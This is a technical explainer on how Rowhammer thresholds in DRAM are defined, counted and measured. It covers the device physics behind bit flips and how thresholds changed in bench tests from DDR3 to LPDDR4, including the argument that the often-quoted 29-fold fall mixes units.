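# Falling Rowhammer thresholds across generations of DRAM

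## What a Rowhammer threshold is and how it is counted

Rowhammer is a fault of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of almost every computer. When a program makes a memory chip open the same row of cells many thousands of times in quick succession, bits can flip in neighboring rows that no program has written to. This breaks memory isolation, the rule that accessing one address must not change the data at any other. Attackers have used Rowhammer to take control of machines and to read data that was not theirs. Intel was filing patents on "row hammer" by 2012, and *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) gave the first academic account.

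The Rowhammer threshold is the number of times a row has to open before a neighbouring row fails. Two values appear often in the literature: 139,000 from the 2014 study, and 4,800 for the weakest chip in a 2020 study. They are in different units, and converting them to a common unit reduces the apparent 29-fold fall by about half.

### Cells, rows and refresh

A DRAM cell stores one bit in a capacitor, which is either charged or empty. An access transistor acts as a switch between the capacitor and the rest of the chip. The cells form a grid. All the transistors in a row share one wire, the wordline, and all the cells in a column share another, the bitline. A bank is a block of rows with its own row buffer, a strip of amplifiers that read the bitlines. The 2014 study gives the example of a 2 GB memory with eight banks of 32,768 rows, each row holding 8 KB.

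To read data, the memory controller (usually part of the processor) first sends an activate command. The wordline's voltage rises, the row's transistors switch on, and each capacitor's charge flows onto its bitline, where the amplifiers detect it. This empties the cells, so the row buffer immediately writes the charge back. The row is now open, and the controller can read any number of columns from the buffer. A precharge command lowers the wordline's voltage and closes the row. Only one row per bank can be open at a time, so a program that reads alternately from two rows of the same bank forces the controller to open and close both rows repeatedly.

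Bit flips come from repeatedly opening and closing a row, not from reading it. Kim and colleagues showed this with two short programs on ordinary Intel and AMD machines. The first alternated reads between two rows of one bank and flushed the processor's cache after each read, so every read went to memory. On one Intel machine, it flipped about 11,400 bits from 0 to 1. The second program read from a single row and flipped no bits, because the controller opened that row once and served all the reads from the buffer.

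Capacitors leak charge, so the chip has to recharge them. In DDR3, the memory standard of that time and the predecessor of DDR4 and DDR5, a cell must hold its bit for at least 64 ms. Every 64 ms, the controller sends 8,192 refresh commands, one every 7.8 µs, which together recharge every row once. The 64 ms period is called the refresh window. It is the same length in DDR4 and typically 32 ms in DDR5. Opening a row is electrically the same as refreshing it, so the row that a program hammers keeps its own data.

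Each time a row's wordline goes up and down, some cells in nearby rows lose a little more charge than they otherwise would. One activation makes no visible difference, but after enough of them, the charge in a weak cell drops below the level that the amplifiers can detect. A refresh before that point restores the cell to full charge, while a refresh after it reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength. In *RowHammer*, a later summary of the work, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) note that any given cell flips in only one direction, from charged to empty, which is a good sign that lost charge is the cause.

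The row that opens repeatedly is the aggressor row, and the row that loses bits is the victim row. The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations within one refresh window that causes a bit flip. It can refer to a row, a chip or a module (the circuit board that carries several chips), and a chip's threshold is that of its weakest row. *DiscoRD* (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) notes that the DRAM standards do not specify a threshold and that manufacturers do not disclose theirs, so every figure in the literature comes from testing.

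### Three ways of counting

In 2014 the testers used single-sided hammering, in which they hammered one aggressor row at a time and counted how often it was activated. The figure of 139,000 is the number of activations of that one row.

Kim, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting RowHammer*, hammered both neighbours of the victim row in turn, because this double-sided pattern causes the most flips. They counted one activation of the row above plus one of the row below as a single hammer. Their weakest chip failed at 4,800 hammers, or 4,800 activations of each neighbour and 9,600 in total. Later papers have kept this convention. Olgun and colleagues give an example in which a hammer count of 5 means 10 activations, and Bostancı, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *HARE*, also count each pair as one hammer.

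The third way is to add up the activations of all aggressor rows, whatever the pattern. Yağlıkçı, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *BlockHammer*, do this when they describe the fall as one from 139,200 to 9,600. So do Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *RowPress*, who put it at a factor of 14 for the minimum number of total activations. The conversion is simple:

- single-sided: total activations = activations of the one aggressor row
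- double-sided: total activations = 2 × hammer count

139,000 ÷ 4,800 is about 29, but 139,000 ÷ 9,600 is about 14.5, and only the second calculation uses the same unit for both figures. The figures still come from different hammering patterns. Double-sided hammering disturbs a victim row more effectively than single-sided hammering, so the same chip can show a different total under each pattern. Some of the 14.5-fold difference may therefore come from the change of method rather than from the chips, and only tests that use one pattern on old and new chips can show how much.

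Papers are often careless about these units. *MOAT* (2024), which proposes a defence, repeats from earlier work a decline from 139,000 to 4,800 without mentioning that the unit changes. *MINT* (Qureshi, Qazi and Jaleel, 2024) also compares the two figures directly in its introduction, but later lists single-sided and double-sided thresholds in separate columns of a table. *DAPPER* (2025) gives the same decline as 70,000 to 4,500. The 70,000 is about half of 139,000, so it was probably converted to activations per row. The source of the 4,500 is less clear.

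This factor of two matters to anyone who builds a defence. Suppose that a chip fails at 4,800 hammers, or 9,600 activations in total, and that the defence keeps one counter for each aggressor row. Each of the two counters stands at 4,800 when the chip fails, so a designer who set them to act at 9,600 would be far too late. A counter attached to the victim row would stand at 9,600, because it adds up the disturbance from both sides. *PVAC* (2026), which proposes victim-row counters, uses separate symbols for the two quantities and warns that a defence which counts at the aggressor must set its limit below the total that the victim can withstand. Qureshi and colleagues give both figures for their own design, which can handle a threshold of 2,800 activations in total, or 1,400 for each of two rows.

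### How many activations fit into one refresh window

A bank needs time to open a row, close it and prepare for the next. The minimum time between two activations in the same bank, called tRC, is about 50 ns. Because a refresh clears the disturbance accumulated in a victim row, an attacker has at most one 64 ms refresh window to disturb it, which allows 64 ms ÷ 50 ns = 1.28 million activations.

The true ceiling is a little lower, because a bank cannot open rows while it is refreshing. In the 2014 tests, each of the 8,192 refresh commands took 160 ns, for a total of 1.3 ms per window, and activations were 55 ns apart. The ceiling was therefore (64 − 1.3) ms ÷ 55 ns, or about 1.14 million activations. Software on a real machine achieves fewer. The Intel processors in the same study made 11.6 to 12.3 million memory accesses per second, which is somewhat under 800,000 activations in 64 ms even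 if every access opened a row. The AMD processor made about half as many accesses.

At 50 ns each, 139,000 activations take 7 ms. The 2020 chip is LPDDR4, a low-power memory for phones that activates rows more slowly, so its 9,600 activations take about 0.6 ms. The table shows how many complete runs of each length fit into one window, using the gaps between activations that Kim, Patel and colleagues list for the first three types and that Qureshi and colleagues list for DDR5. It leaves out the time that refresh takes.

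| Memory type | Refresh window | Gap between activations | Activations per bank and window | Runs of 139,000 | Runs of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 64 ms | 52.5 ns | 1,219,000 | 8 | 126 |
| DDR4 | 64 ms | 50 ns | 1,280,000 | 9 | 133 |
| LPDDR4, with a 32 ms window | 32 ms | 60 ns | 533,000 | 3 | 55 |
| DDR5 | 32 ms | 48 ns | 667,000 | 4 | 69 |

These are ceilings for a single bank. A chip has several banks that work in parallel, so an attacker need not stop at one.

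A run of activations counts only if the victim row is not refreshed partway through. A 7 ms run that starts at a random moment in a 64 ms window has roughly an 11% chance of straddling that refresh and losing part of its progress. For a 0.6 ms run, the chance is about 1%. Short runs also leave a defence less time to react. In DDR4, about 156 activations fit between one refresh command and the next, so a run of 139,000 spans about 890 of these intervals and a run of 9,600 about 62. A defence that does its work during refresh commands has only one chance per interval to find the right row. In DDR5, the commands come every 3.9 µs, and Qureshi and colleagues calculate that 73 activations fit between them.

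Kim and colleagues defined their 2014 threshold for a fixed refresh interval of 64 ms and varied the time between activations. The 139,000 activations were therefore spread across the whole interval, about one every 450 ns, rather than issued at full speed in 7 ms. They also tested modules at full speed with progressively shorter refresh intervals, and the errors in the most vulnerable modules disappeared at 8.2 ms. At 55 ns each, 139,000 activations take 7.6 ms, so the two measurements roughly agree.

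### How a bench test finds the threshold

Newer chips come with protections that a tester has to get out of the way or at least allow for:

- Target Row Refresh (TRR) is logic inside the chip that tries to spot aggressor rows and refreshes their neighbours early, by methods that no major maker had disclosed when *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) appeared.
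- Refresh Management (RFM) is a DDR5 command that gives the chip a short pause, 195 ns in the example that *Chronus* (2025) uses, in which to refresh likely victim rows.
- Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC), an option that the industry's standards body JEDEC added to DDR5 in April 2024, keeps a counter for every row and alerts the system when one of them climbs too high.
- On-die ECC is an error-correcting code inside the chip, which can usually repair one wrong bit in each 128-bit word.

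A characterization study tries to measure the cells themselves. Researchers plug the memory into a board with a programmable chip (an FPGA) that can send DRAM commands at exact times, and they use heaters to hold the temperature steady. Kim, Patel and colleagues tested at 50 °C, and Bostancı and colleagues tested mostly at 80 °C.

Testers then turn off refresh during the hammering. This also stops TRR, which acts only during refresh commands. But without refresh, ordinary leakage can also flip bits, and these flips look just like Rowhammer flips, so the run must finish within the normal refresh window. Kim, Patel and colleagues kept their runs below 32 ms, and Yağlıkçı and colleagues stopped testing a row after 60 ms in their RowPress experiments on DDR4.

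On-die ECC is harder to deal with. Testers of DDR4 check that their chips don't have it, but all the LPDDR4 chips in the 2020 study did, and it could not be turned off. It would have corrected any lone flipped bit before the testers could see it, so the first flip in each of those chips, including the 4,800-hammer one, probably happened at a lower count than the study recorded.

Next the tester has to find out which rows are physically adjacent. The controller's row numbers do not follow the physical order on the chip, because makers rearrange them to suit the layout and to replace faulty rows with spares. Yağlıkçı and colleagues explain that makers keep the scheme secret because it would reveal details of the design and of the factory's yield. To work it out, the tester hammers one row, takes the rows with the most flips as its neighbours, and repeats this across the chip. In one maker's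 LPDDR4 chips, Kim, Patel and colleagues found that each pair of consecutive row numbers shared one wordline, so they had to open rows N − 2 and N + 2 to hammer both sides of row N. Opening N − 1 and N + 1, as usual, would have missed the real neighbours on one side and made the chip seem less vulnerable than it was.

The contents of the rows matter as well. A common choice is to fill the victim row with zeros and the aggressor rows with ones, but no single pattern exposes every weak cell, so careful studies try several and keep the one that does the most damage. With the data in place, one trial in the routine of Kim, Patel and colleagues goes like this:

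1. Switch off refresh.
2. Refresh the victim row once, so that it starts with a full charge.
3. Open the first neighbour, then the second, as fast as the timing rules permit, and repeat for the chosen number of hammers.
4. Switch refresh back on, read the data and record every bit that has changed.
5. Restore the flipped bits and go on to the next hammer count.

Each activation in step 3 keeps the row open for about 35 ns, the shortest time the standard allows. This open time is part of the threshold's definition, because a row that stays open longer does more damage per activation.

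Testers then search for the lowest hammer count that flips a bit. The 2020 study tested counts from 2,000 to 150,000 and recorded no threshold for chips without bit flips in that range. More recent studies mostly use a binary search instead. If 10,000 hammers flip a bit and 5,000 do not, the next trial uses 7,500, and the interval keeps halving until two successive results differ by no more than 1%. Bostancı and colleagues run the search five times for each row and keep the lowest result, because the count at which a row fails varies between runs.

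Olgun and colleagues estimate that a trial of 10,000 hammers takes 0.9 ms. A DDR4 module with 16 banks of 65,536 rows has more than a million rows, so testing each one once takes hundreds of seconds, and repeating the test or varying the temperature and data takes longer. Most studies therefore test a sample. Bostancı and colleagues took 3,000 rows from one bank of each module, and Olgun and colleagues took one row in sixteen from the banks they tested. The lowest threshold in such a sample is only an upper bound on the module's threshold, because an untested row may fail after fewer hammers.

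## Device physics: why smaller cells flip after fewer activations

A bench test can count activations but can't show the charge inside the chip, so in 2014 Kim and colleagues could only offer hypotheses about how a switching wordline affects the cells beside it. A voltage change on one wordline might induce noise on the next and briefly turn its transistors partly on. Switching might also speed up the flow of charge through a bridge, a manufacturing fault that connects two parts of the chip, or inject energetic electrons into neighbouring rows. *RowHammer: A Retrospective* (2019) reports that at least two major manufacturers later confirmed all three as potential causes. Device research has since concentrated on noise between wordlines and on electrons, mostly those that defects in the silicon trap and release.

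### Two kinds of neighbour

In the standard layout of modern DRAM, two cells in adjacent rows share one island of silicon. The bitline connects to the middle of the island and the two capacitors connect to its ends. Each cell's wordline crosses the island between the bitline and that cell's capacitor. Two more wordlines run past the ends of the island through insulating material. They belong to other rows and control neither cell, but they lie close to the capacitors' contacts.

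A victim cell therefore has a different kind of aggressor on each side. The neighbouring wordline crosses the victim's island on the far side of the bitline contact, while the passing wordline runs outside the island, closer to the victim's capacitor. Because the islands alternate along a row, the same aggressor row is the neighbouring wordline for half the cells in the victim row and the passing wordline for the other half. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026), which compares simulated cells with real DDR4 chips, uses this layout to explain why some bits flip from 1 to 0 and others from 0 to 1.

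### How electrons get in and out

Etching the silicon leaves traps, defects at its surface that can hold an electron for a while. When the neighbouring wordline is the aggressor, each activation works like this:

1. The wordline switches on, its voltage attracts electrons, and traps near it capture some of them.
2. The wordline switches off and the traps release the electrons into the silicon.
3. Most of them end up somewhere harmless, but a few reach the victim's capacitor and lower its voltage.

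After enough activation cycles, a stored 1 reads as a 0. In Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM’s Persistent Threat To Chip Security*, Andy Walker of the memory company Spin Memory described each cycle as "a puff of electrons".

The passing wordline has the opposite effect. When it switches on, it draws electrons towards itself from the victim's capacitor. Most return when it switches off, but some escape to the bitline contact or deeper into the silicon. Losing negative charge raises the capacitor's voltage, and a stored 0 eventually reads as a 1. The older explanation, that hammering only drains charged cells, is therefore incomplete.

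An experiment on DDR4 chips supports the role of traps. *Estimation of the Trap Energy Characteristics of Row Hammer-Affected Cells* (2022) reports that the number of hammers needed for a flip first fell and then levelled off as the aggressor row stayed closed for longer between activations. Traps would produce this pattern because they need time to release their electrons and eventually have none left.

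Noise between wordlines adds to the leakage. Two parallel wires act as a weak capacitor, so a voltage jump on one slightly shifts the voltage on the other. In the 2026 simulations, an open wordline is at 2.5 V and a closed one at −0.2 V. If 12% of that 2.7 V swing couples across, the victim's wordline rises to 0.124 V. This mainly promotes flips from 0 to 1. With the capacitor at 0 V and the bitline at 0.5 V, the transistor's gate is slightly above its lower terminal, and a small current starts to flow. If the capacitor is at 1 V instead, the bitline is the lower terminal, and almost no current flows because the gate is still 0.376 V below it.

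The simulation uses a 10-femtofarad capacitor and treats a cell as failed once its voltage has moved by 0.1 V, which corresponds to about 6,200 electrons. Spread over the 9,600 activations of the weakest chip from 2020, that would be about two-thirds of an electron per activation. A real chip may tolerate a larger shift than 0.1 V, but each activation would still have to move very little charge.

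### Where simulations and chips disagreed

Until recently, simulations did not match real chips on the direction of the flips. Device researchers run these simulations with TCAD (technology computer-aided design), software that calculates how charge moves through a detailed model of a transistor. In the leading TCAD study of double-sided hammering, the passing wordline opened just as the traps near the neighbouring wordline released their electrons, and the passing wordline's field pulled those electrons towards the victim. This greatly strengthened flips from 1 to 0 and eliminated flips from 0 to 1.

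Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction on 96 DDR4 chips from the three major makers in *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance*. They filled each victim row with all ones or all zeros and raised the hammer count in steps of 1,000. Every type of chip showed flips in both directions. Flips from 0 to 1, which the prediction ruled out, needed 24.7% fewer hammers on average than flips from 1 to 0. At 500,000 hammers, however, there were about twice as many flips from 1 to 0 as from 0 to 1.

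The error might have come from how the chips' data was interpreted. Some cells store a 1 as a high voltage and others as a low one, so a flip from 0 to 1 does not necessarily mean that the voltage rose. To tell the two kinds apart, Luo and colleagues stopped refreshing the cells and let them leak, assuming that only a high voltage leaks away. They acknowledged that this method might not fully work on modern chips.

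The 2026 study makes that explanation less likely. The researchers hammered the rows above and below the victim row separately. Wherever the upper row flipped bits from 0 to 1, the lower row flipped them from 1 to 0, and the positions alternated in a pattern that repeated every 64 or 512 bits. A mistake about how a cell stores a 1 would reverse the flips from both sides, so it cannot explain why the direction depended on which side was hammered. The flip directions matched the inferred wordline layout completely in all but one module, where 99.7% matched.

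The researchers then built a TCAD model with the dimensions of a recent cell and placed a single trap in different positions. They compared the results with the chips in three respects.

Double-sided hammering produced only flips from 1 to 0 when the trap was near the neighbouring wordline, and only flips from 0 to 1 when it was near the passing wordline. If the trap's position determines the direction of the flip, few cells should flip both ways. This is consistent with measurements on real chips, where on average only 1.5% to 6.8% of the affected positions in a module flipped both ways after 1.28 million hammers.

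With equal trap densities on both sides, a flip from 0 to 1 took fewer activations in the model than a flip from 1 to 0, as it does in the chips. The passing wordline is closer to the victim's capacitor, so the electrons have a shorter path, and coupling between wordlines also favours flips from 0 to 1.

The study suggests that flips from 1 to 0 become more common at high counts because manufacturing leaves more traps near the neighbouring wordline, where the etched shape is more complicated. It does not simulate this effect, and it identifies no direct comparison of trap densities in the two places.

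Keeping a row open for a long time is a second way to disturb cells. The older models also predicted that this would flip bits in both directions, but real chips show almost only flips from 1 to 0. Measurements on test transistors helped to explain why flips from 0 to 1 are so rare. Current flowed through the victim's transistor in the direction that would cause them only when the neighbouring wordline reached 4 V, and it was strong enough to flip a bit only at 4.5 V, far above the normal 2.5 V.

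In the model, double-sided hammering needed about 75% fewer activations than single-sided hammering to flip the simulated cell, counting the activations of both aggressors. A fourfold difference from the hammering pattern alone would account for a good part of the 14.5-fold fall from 139,000 to 9,600 activations. This result comes from one simulated cell with one trap, though, so it is little guide to the ratio in the weakest cell of a real chip.

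### Lower wordline voltage as a test of the mechanism

If the voltage swing on the aggressor's wordline causes the damage, a smaller swing should cause less, because traps would capture fewer electrons and less noise would couple to the next wordline. Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested this on 272 DDR4 chips in *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Wordline Voltage*. DDR4 takes its wordline voltage from a separate pin, so they could control it with their own power supply without changing any other voltage. They lowered it from the normal 2.5 V in steps of 0.1 V until the module stopped working. At each step, they tested about 4,000 rows per module with double-sided hammering, ten times each, and kept the lowest count.

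The threshold rose in 69.3% of the rows. The average increase was 7.4%, and the largest was 85.8%, in a Samsung module at 1.6 V. With 300,000 hammers per aggressor row, the number of flipped cells fell by 15.2% on average.

In 14.2% of the rows, the threshold fell instead, by up to 9.1%. Yağlıkçı and colleagues suspect that the cells in these rows started with less charge, because the wordline voltage also controls how far the victim's own transistor opens when the cell recharges. In their circuit simulation, a cell reached its full 1.2 V with the wordline at 2.0 V but only 0.98 V with it at 1.7 V. A cell that starts with less charge can lose less before it fails. The researchers could not measure the voltage on a real capacitor, so this remains an inference.

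The small average of 7.4% is weaker evidence against the mechanism than it looks, because it combines large and very small reductions in voltage. Some modules worked down to 1.4 V, while others worked only down to 2.4 V. Lower voltage also recharges cells less fully, which hides some of the benefit. Some of the changes in individual rows may be noise, though, because in a tenth of the measurements the spread between repeated runs was at least 8% of the mean. The share of rows that improved also varied by maker, from 50.9% at Micron to 83.5% at SK Hynix.

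The experiment supports the claim that switching the wordline causes the disturbance. It cannot distinguish the effect of trapped electrons from that of coupling, because a lower voltage weakens both.

### What shrinking changes

In 2014, Kim and colleagues gave three reasons why denser memory should be easier to disturb. A small cell holds less charge, so a smaller loss is enough to corrupt it. Cells and wires that are closer together affect each other more. Cells manufactured at a smaller scale also vary more, so more of them are unusually weak.

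According to later work, less space between wordlines lets more of the voltage swing couple across and gives released electrons a shorter distance to travel. *Mitigation of 1-Row Hammer in BCAT Structures Through Buried Oxide Integration* (2024), a TCAD study of flips from 0 to 1, found that a narrower silicon island made each pulse of the passing wordline more harmful, because electrons that the wordline had pulled out of the capacitor were less likely to return. Naga Chandrasekaran of Micron has warned that as the spacing shrinks, rows two or more away from the aggressor could also be affected.

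Lower stored charge may explain less of the recent change than the 2014 account suggests. The 2024 study models a cell from the 2y generation, with features of 20 to 29 nanometres, and the 2026 study models one from the 1z generation, with features below 20 nanometres. Both assume a capacitance of 10 femtofarads. Although this value is a modelling choice, it implies that a cell can become narrower without a proportional loss of capacitance.

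Variation is harder to avoid in smaller cells. Modern DRAM uses buried-channel transistors, whose gate sits in a trench etched into the silicon. Makers adopted this design because the channels of flat transistors had become so short that the transistors leaked when off. Sun, Baac and Shin (2022), in *Simulation Study*, varied the shape of a buried-channel transistor, including its trench depth and fin width, and concluded that small deviations can matter more than expected at very small sizes.

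Capacity alone also lowers a chip's threshold, even if the quality of the cells stays the same. Let F(h) be the share of cells that flip by hammer count h. A chip with N cells then has about N × F(h) flips at that count, and its first flip comes roughly where

N × F(h) = 1.

Going from a 2 Gb chip to a 16 Gb chip multiplies the number of cells, N, by eight, so the first flip comes at the hammer count h where F, the fraction of cells that flip, is an eighth as large. If, for illustration, F grows with the third power of h, the threshold falls by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. If F grows with the sixth power, the threshold falls by a factor of about 1.4. The extra cells therefore lower the threshold less when F rises more steeply with h, and that steepness can only be determined by measurement.

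### Why this gives no number for the next generation

If a maker shrinks a cell and changes nothing else, all these effects should lower its threshold. But makers also change materials, doping and the shape of the transistor, and a revised design can withstand more hammering than the one before. In tests by Luo and colleagues, flips from 0 to 1 began at an average of about 17,000 hammers in revision A of Samsung's 16 Gb chip, 26,400 in revision B and 11,400 in revision C.

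A simulation would need the number and locations of the traps as inputs, and these depend on the quality of the etching and the oxide as well as on the cell's dimensions. In the 2024 study, the disturbance grew with trap density and with how tightly the traps hold their electrons. It also grew with trap depth, until the traps lay below the bottom of the wordline. In the 2026 study, the density of a different kind of trap, deep in the silicon, determined whether holding the passing wordline open for longer raised or lowered the number of activations needed to flip a 0 to a 1. The researchers reproduced the trend seen in real chips by setting that density low, which is a reasonable way to find a missing cause but does not amount to predicting the trend.

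Each study also models only one generation, so neither tests the trend across generations. A chip's threshold depends on its rarest cells, perhaps one in several billion, while a simulation usually models a typical structure with a trap deliberately added. A cell's leakage may also change over time. *DejaVu* (2026) raises the possibility that writing data to a row changes which traps are full, and therefore how much the row leaks when its neighbours are later hammered.

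Device physics is therefore a good reason to expect lower thresholds from denser cells of the same design, but it is not enough to predict whether the next chip will fail at 4,000 hammers or 2,000. The 2026 study concludes that testing real chips remains essential.

### What a manufacturer can change in the cell

A manufacturer can reduce the number of traps with a better oxide, block the route the electrons take, or weaken the field that moves them. In the 2024 study, a buried layer of oxide below the transistor made it harder for electrons to escape to the bitline, which reduced the disturbance behind 0-to-1 flips by about 25%. Making the layer thicker increased the disturbance, as did widening it past an optimum. *Row hammer-induced D0 failure improvement in sub-20 nm DRAM* proposes an air gap under the passing wordline to weaken its electric field. Both results come from simulation.

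*Mitigating Row Hammer Effect in 10-nm Node DRAM by Maximizing Word-Line Separation* describes a reshaped buried transistor that leaves more space between wordlines without spreading the rows further apart. The extra space reduces both coupling and electron migration, and chips built with the design had notably fewer failed bits. If this holds in production, manufacturers could pack cells more densely without the threshold falling in proportion.

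Memory companies are also researching a vertical cell, in which the transistor stands upright. Its layout is called 4F² because each cell occupies four squares of side F, the smallest feature size, compared with six in today's 6F² layout. At the same feature size, the cell takes up a third less area, so by the scaling argument alone it should be more vulnerable. But neighbouring cells would no longer share a piece of silicon, which would remove the path that released electrons take today. Some designs also grow the silicon instead of etching it, which leaves fewer traps.

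In Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM's Whac‑A‑Mole Security Crisis*, Xi-Wei Lin of the chip-design software company Synopsys says he expects the vertical cell to leave Rowhammer "largely diminished". Spin Memory had earlier proposed a vertical transistor with a buried layer beneath it to block stray electrons. Neither expectation is based on a published threshold for a mass-produced vertical chip. Coupling between wordlines could persist, and without a contact to the silicon below, positive charge can build up in a vertical transistor and make it leak more when it is off.

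Semiconductor Engineering puts production of the vertical cell "some years away". Memory already in use would keep its existing cells and often stays in service for many years.

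## Bench tests from DDR3 to LPDDR4, 2014 to 2020

The claim that Rowhammer thresholds fell steeply up to 2020 rests on two sets of bench tests. In 2014, Kim and colleagues tested DDR3 modules and found most of them vulnerable. In 2020, Kim, Patel and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, compared older and newer chips of three memory types. Both teams anonymize the three major manufacturers as A, B and C, and the same letter may refer to different companies in the two studies.

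### DDR3 modules from 2008 to 2014

The 2014 study covered 129 modules with 972 chips. It excluded the denser chips of the time because the test boards could only handle chips of up to 2 Gb. The researchers kept the modules at 50 °C and hammered one row at a time, with an activation every 55 ns. Unlike later testers, they left refresh running at its normal interval of 64 ms. They hammered each row for twice that long, so that the hammering covered at least one complete refresh window for its neighbours. They ran the test twice, the second time with every bit inverted, because almost every vulnerable cell flipped in only one direction.

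Bits flipped in 110 of the 129 modules, including all 86 from 2012 and 2013. None flipped in the 11 modules older than late June 2010, but only two modules dated from before 2010, too few to show that earlier memory was safe. In the worst module, about 10 million cells flipped in 2 GB, or one cell in 1,700. The worst modules from the other two makers had rates of about one in 6,700 and one in 53,000.

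For each maker, the number of flips jumped at some manufacture date and then declined. Maker B's modules from November 2011 had an average of 2.2 million vulnerable cells, while a module from February 2014 whose chips carried the same die version had 7,500. Kim and colleagues suggest that the jumps came when a maker moved to a new manufacturing process, and that later adjustments made the process more reliable again. If so, a comparison of two dates can show a rise or a fall depending on how each date relates to a process change.

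Kim and colleagues measured thresholds on a much smaller sample. They chose one module from each of three makers, each with the most or second most flips among that maker's modules, and tested only the first of its eight banks. The fewest activations of a single row that flipped a bit in each bank were 139,000, 155,000 and 284,000. In the bank with the 139,000 figure, the flips disappeared when the researchers slowed the activations to one every 500 ns, or about 125,000 per refresh window, so its true threshold was between 125,000 and 139,000.

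The well-known figure of 139,000 is thus the lowest among three banks, not among all 129 modules. The modules were a sensible choice because the batches with the most flips also tended to need the shortest refresh interval to prevent them. But a module's first flip comes from its weakest cell, and a module with fewer vulnerable cells could still contain a weaker one.

How much extra capacity lowers a threshold depends on how steeply the number of flips rises with the number of activations. Kim and colleagues varied the refresh interval on the same three modules from 10 to 128 ms, which changed the number of activations in proportion. In their fitted curves, the number of flips rises as the interval to the power of 6.2 for maker A's module and 7.3 for the other two. At those rates, a chip with eight times as many cells of the same quality would have a threshold lower by a factor of only 1.3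 to 1.4. This estimate is rough because a longer interval also gives each cell more time to leak.

### The comparison of three memory types in 2020

Kim, Patel and colleagues tested 1,580 chips from 300 modules: 408 DDR3, 652 DDR4 and 520 LPDDR4. They again worked at 50 °C, but used double-sided hammering and the most harmful data pattern for each kind of chip. The LPDDR4 chips came from either the 1x technology node or the smaller 1y node. The researchers did not know the nodes of the DDR3 and DDR4 chips, so they sorted these into "old" and "new".

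The table gives the lowest threshold of any chip in each group, in thousands of hammers, with the number of modules tested in brackets. One hammer is one activation of each neighbour.

| Memory type and node | Maker A | Maker B | Maker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3, old | 69.2 (10) | 157 (11) | 155 (7) |
| DDR3, new | 85 (10) | 22.4 (9) | 24 (13) |
| DDR4, old | 17.5 (16) | 30 (3) | 87 (18) |
| DDR4, new | 10 (43) | 25 (2) | 40 (28) |
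| LPDDR4, 1x | 43.2 (3) | 16.8 (45) | none |
| LPDDR4, 1y | 4.8 (46) | none | 9.6 (36) |

The researchers could not get chips for two combinations of maker and node because of confidentiality. The values of 157 and 155 are above the tests' stated upper limit of 150,000 hammers, and the study counts both groups as free of flips below that limit, so the values are safest read as "more than 150".

In seven cases, the table lists both an older and a newer group of the same memory type from the same maker. The lowest threshold fell in six of them, by factors from 1.2 for maker B's DDR4 to 9 for maker A's LPDDR4. It rose only in maker A's DDR3, from 69,200 to 85,000. The change is even clearer in the share of DDR3 chips with any flips below 150,000 hammers, which rose from none of 88 old chips to 44 of 52 new ones for maker B, and from none of 28 to 96 of 104 for maker C.

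Thresholds sometimes rose from one memory type to the next. Maker C's old DDR4 chips withstood 3.6 times as many hammers as its new DDR3 chips, and maker A's 1x LPDDR4 chips withstood more than four times as many as its new DDR4 chips.

### A 14-fold or a 29-fold fall

Later papers repeat the 29-fold figure, which overstates the fall by roughly a factor of two because it compares a count of activations with a count of hammers. *Scalable and Secure Row-Swap* (2022) reports a fall of nearly 29-fold, and *Scalable and Configurable Tracking for Any Rowhammer Threshold* (2023) rounds the figure up to 30.

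The 2020 study makes a better comparison possible, because it tested old DDR3 with the same double-sided pattern as the newer chips. The ratio is then the same in either unit:

- hammers: 69,200 ÷ 4,800 = 14.4
- total activations: 138,400 ÷ 9,600 = 14.4

*ABACuS* (2023) uses this starting point and reports that the threshold is 14.4 times lower in the weakest LPDDR4 chip and 6.9 times lower in the weakest DDR4 chip. *QPRAC* (2025) reports a nearly 16-fold fall, from 70,000 to 4,500.

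Tests on the same chips show that the hammering pattern affects how easily bits flip. In the DDR4 experiments of *RowPress*, single-sided hammering needed at least 10,000 more total activations than double-sided hammering for almost every chip revision when rows stayed open only briefly. With as many activations as possible in 60 ms, single-sided hammering flipped up to 0.7% of the bits in a row of one Samsung module, and double-sided hammering flipped up to 9.5%. In one Micron module, the rates were 7.4% and 39.2%. The earlier DDR3 results don't isolate this effect because they come from different modules. The old DDR3 chips in the 2020 study failed at 138,400 total activations with double-sided hammering, and the 2014 module failed at 139,000 with single-sided hammering.

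The threshold also depends on the order of the activations. *DRAM Bender* (2022) reports that alternating between a row's two neighbours causes the first bit flip in fewer activations than hammering one neighbour in a long block and then the other.

The 2014 module would therefore probably have failed sooner under double-sided hammering, but nobody has published that measurement for it. If double-sided hammering needed a third fewer activations in total, the module would have failed at about 46,000 hammers, and the fall to 4,800 would be just under 10-fold. If it needed 75% fewer, as in the simulated cell described earlier, the module would have failed at about 17,000 hammers, and the fall would be less than 4-fold. The second case is extreme because it applies the result for one simulated cell to a whole bank of real cells.

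Starting from 69,200 hammers avoids such assumptions, but that figure comes from a single batch of three maker A modules from August 2012. No other old DDR3 module from makers A, B or C failed below 150,000 hammers. The sample may have missed a weaker module from those years, and the 2014 module may well have been one. If so, the true fall in the lowest threshold was smaller than 14.4-fold. The later figure of 4,800 may also be too high, which would make the fall larger.

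### More flips, farther away and in the same word

A threshold describes only the weakest cell, so Kim, Patel and colleagues also measured how many cells flipped at higher counts. They hammered every row between 10,000 and 150,000 times and found that the number of flips followed a power law in the hammer count, as in the 2014 tests. From old to new DDR4, the flip rate at a given count rose on average for all three makers.

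Flips also reached farther from the hammered rows. To compare strong and weak chips fairly, the researchers hammered each chip just enough to flip one bit in a million. In DDR3 and DDR4, flips reached at most two rows from the victim row between the two aggressors. In 1y LPDDR4, they reached up to six rows from it, or five from the nearer aggressor. The number of flips fell with distance. Rows two positions from the middle victim row have an aggressor on only one side and had fewer flips than it did, as expected if double-sided hammering is more effective.

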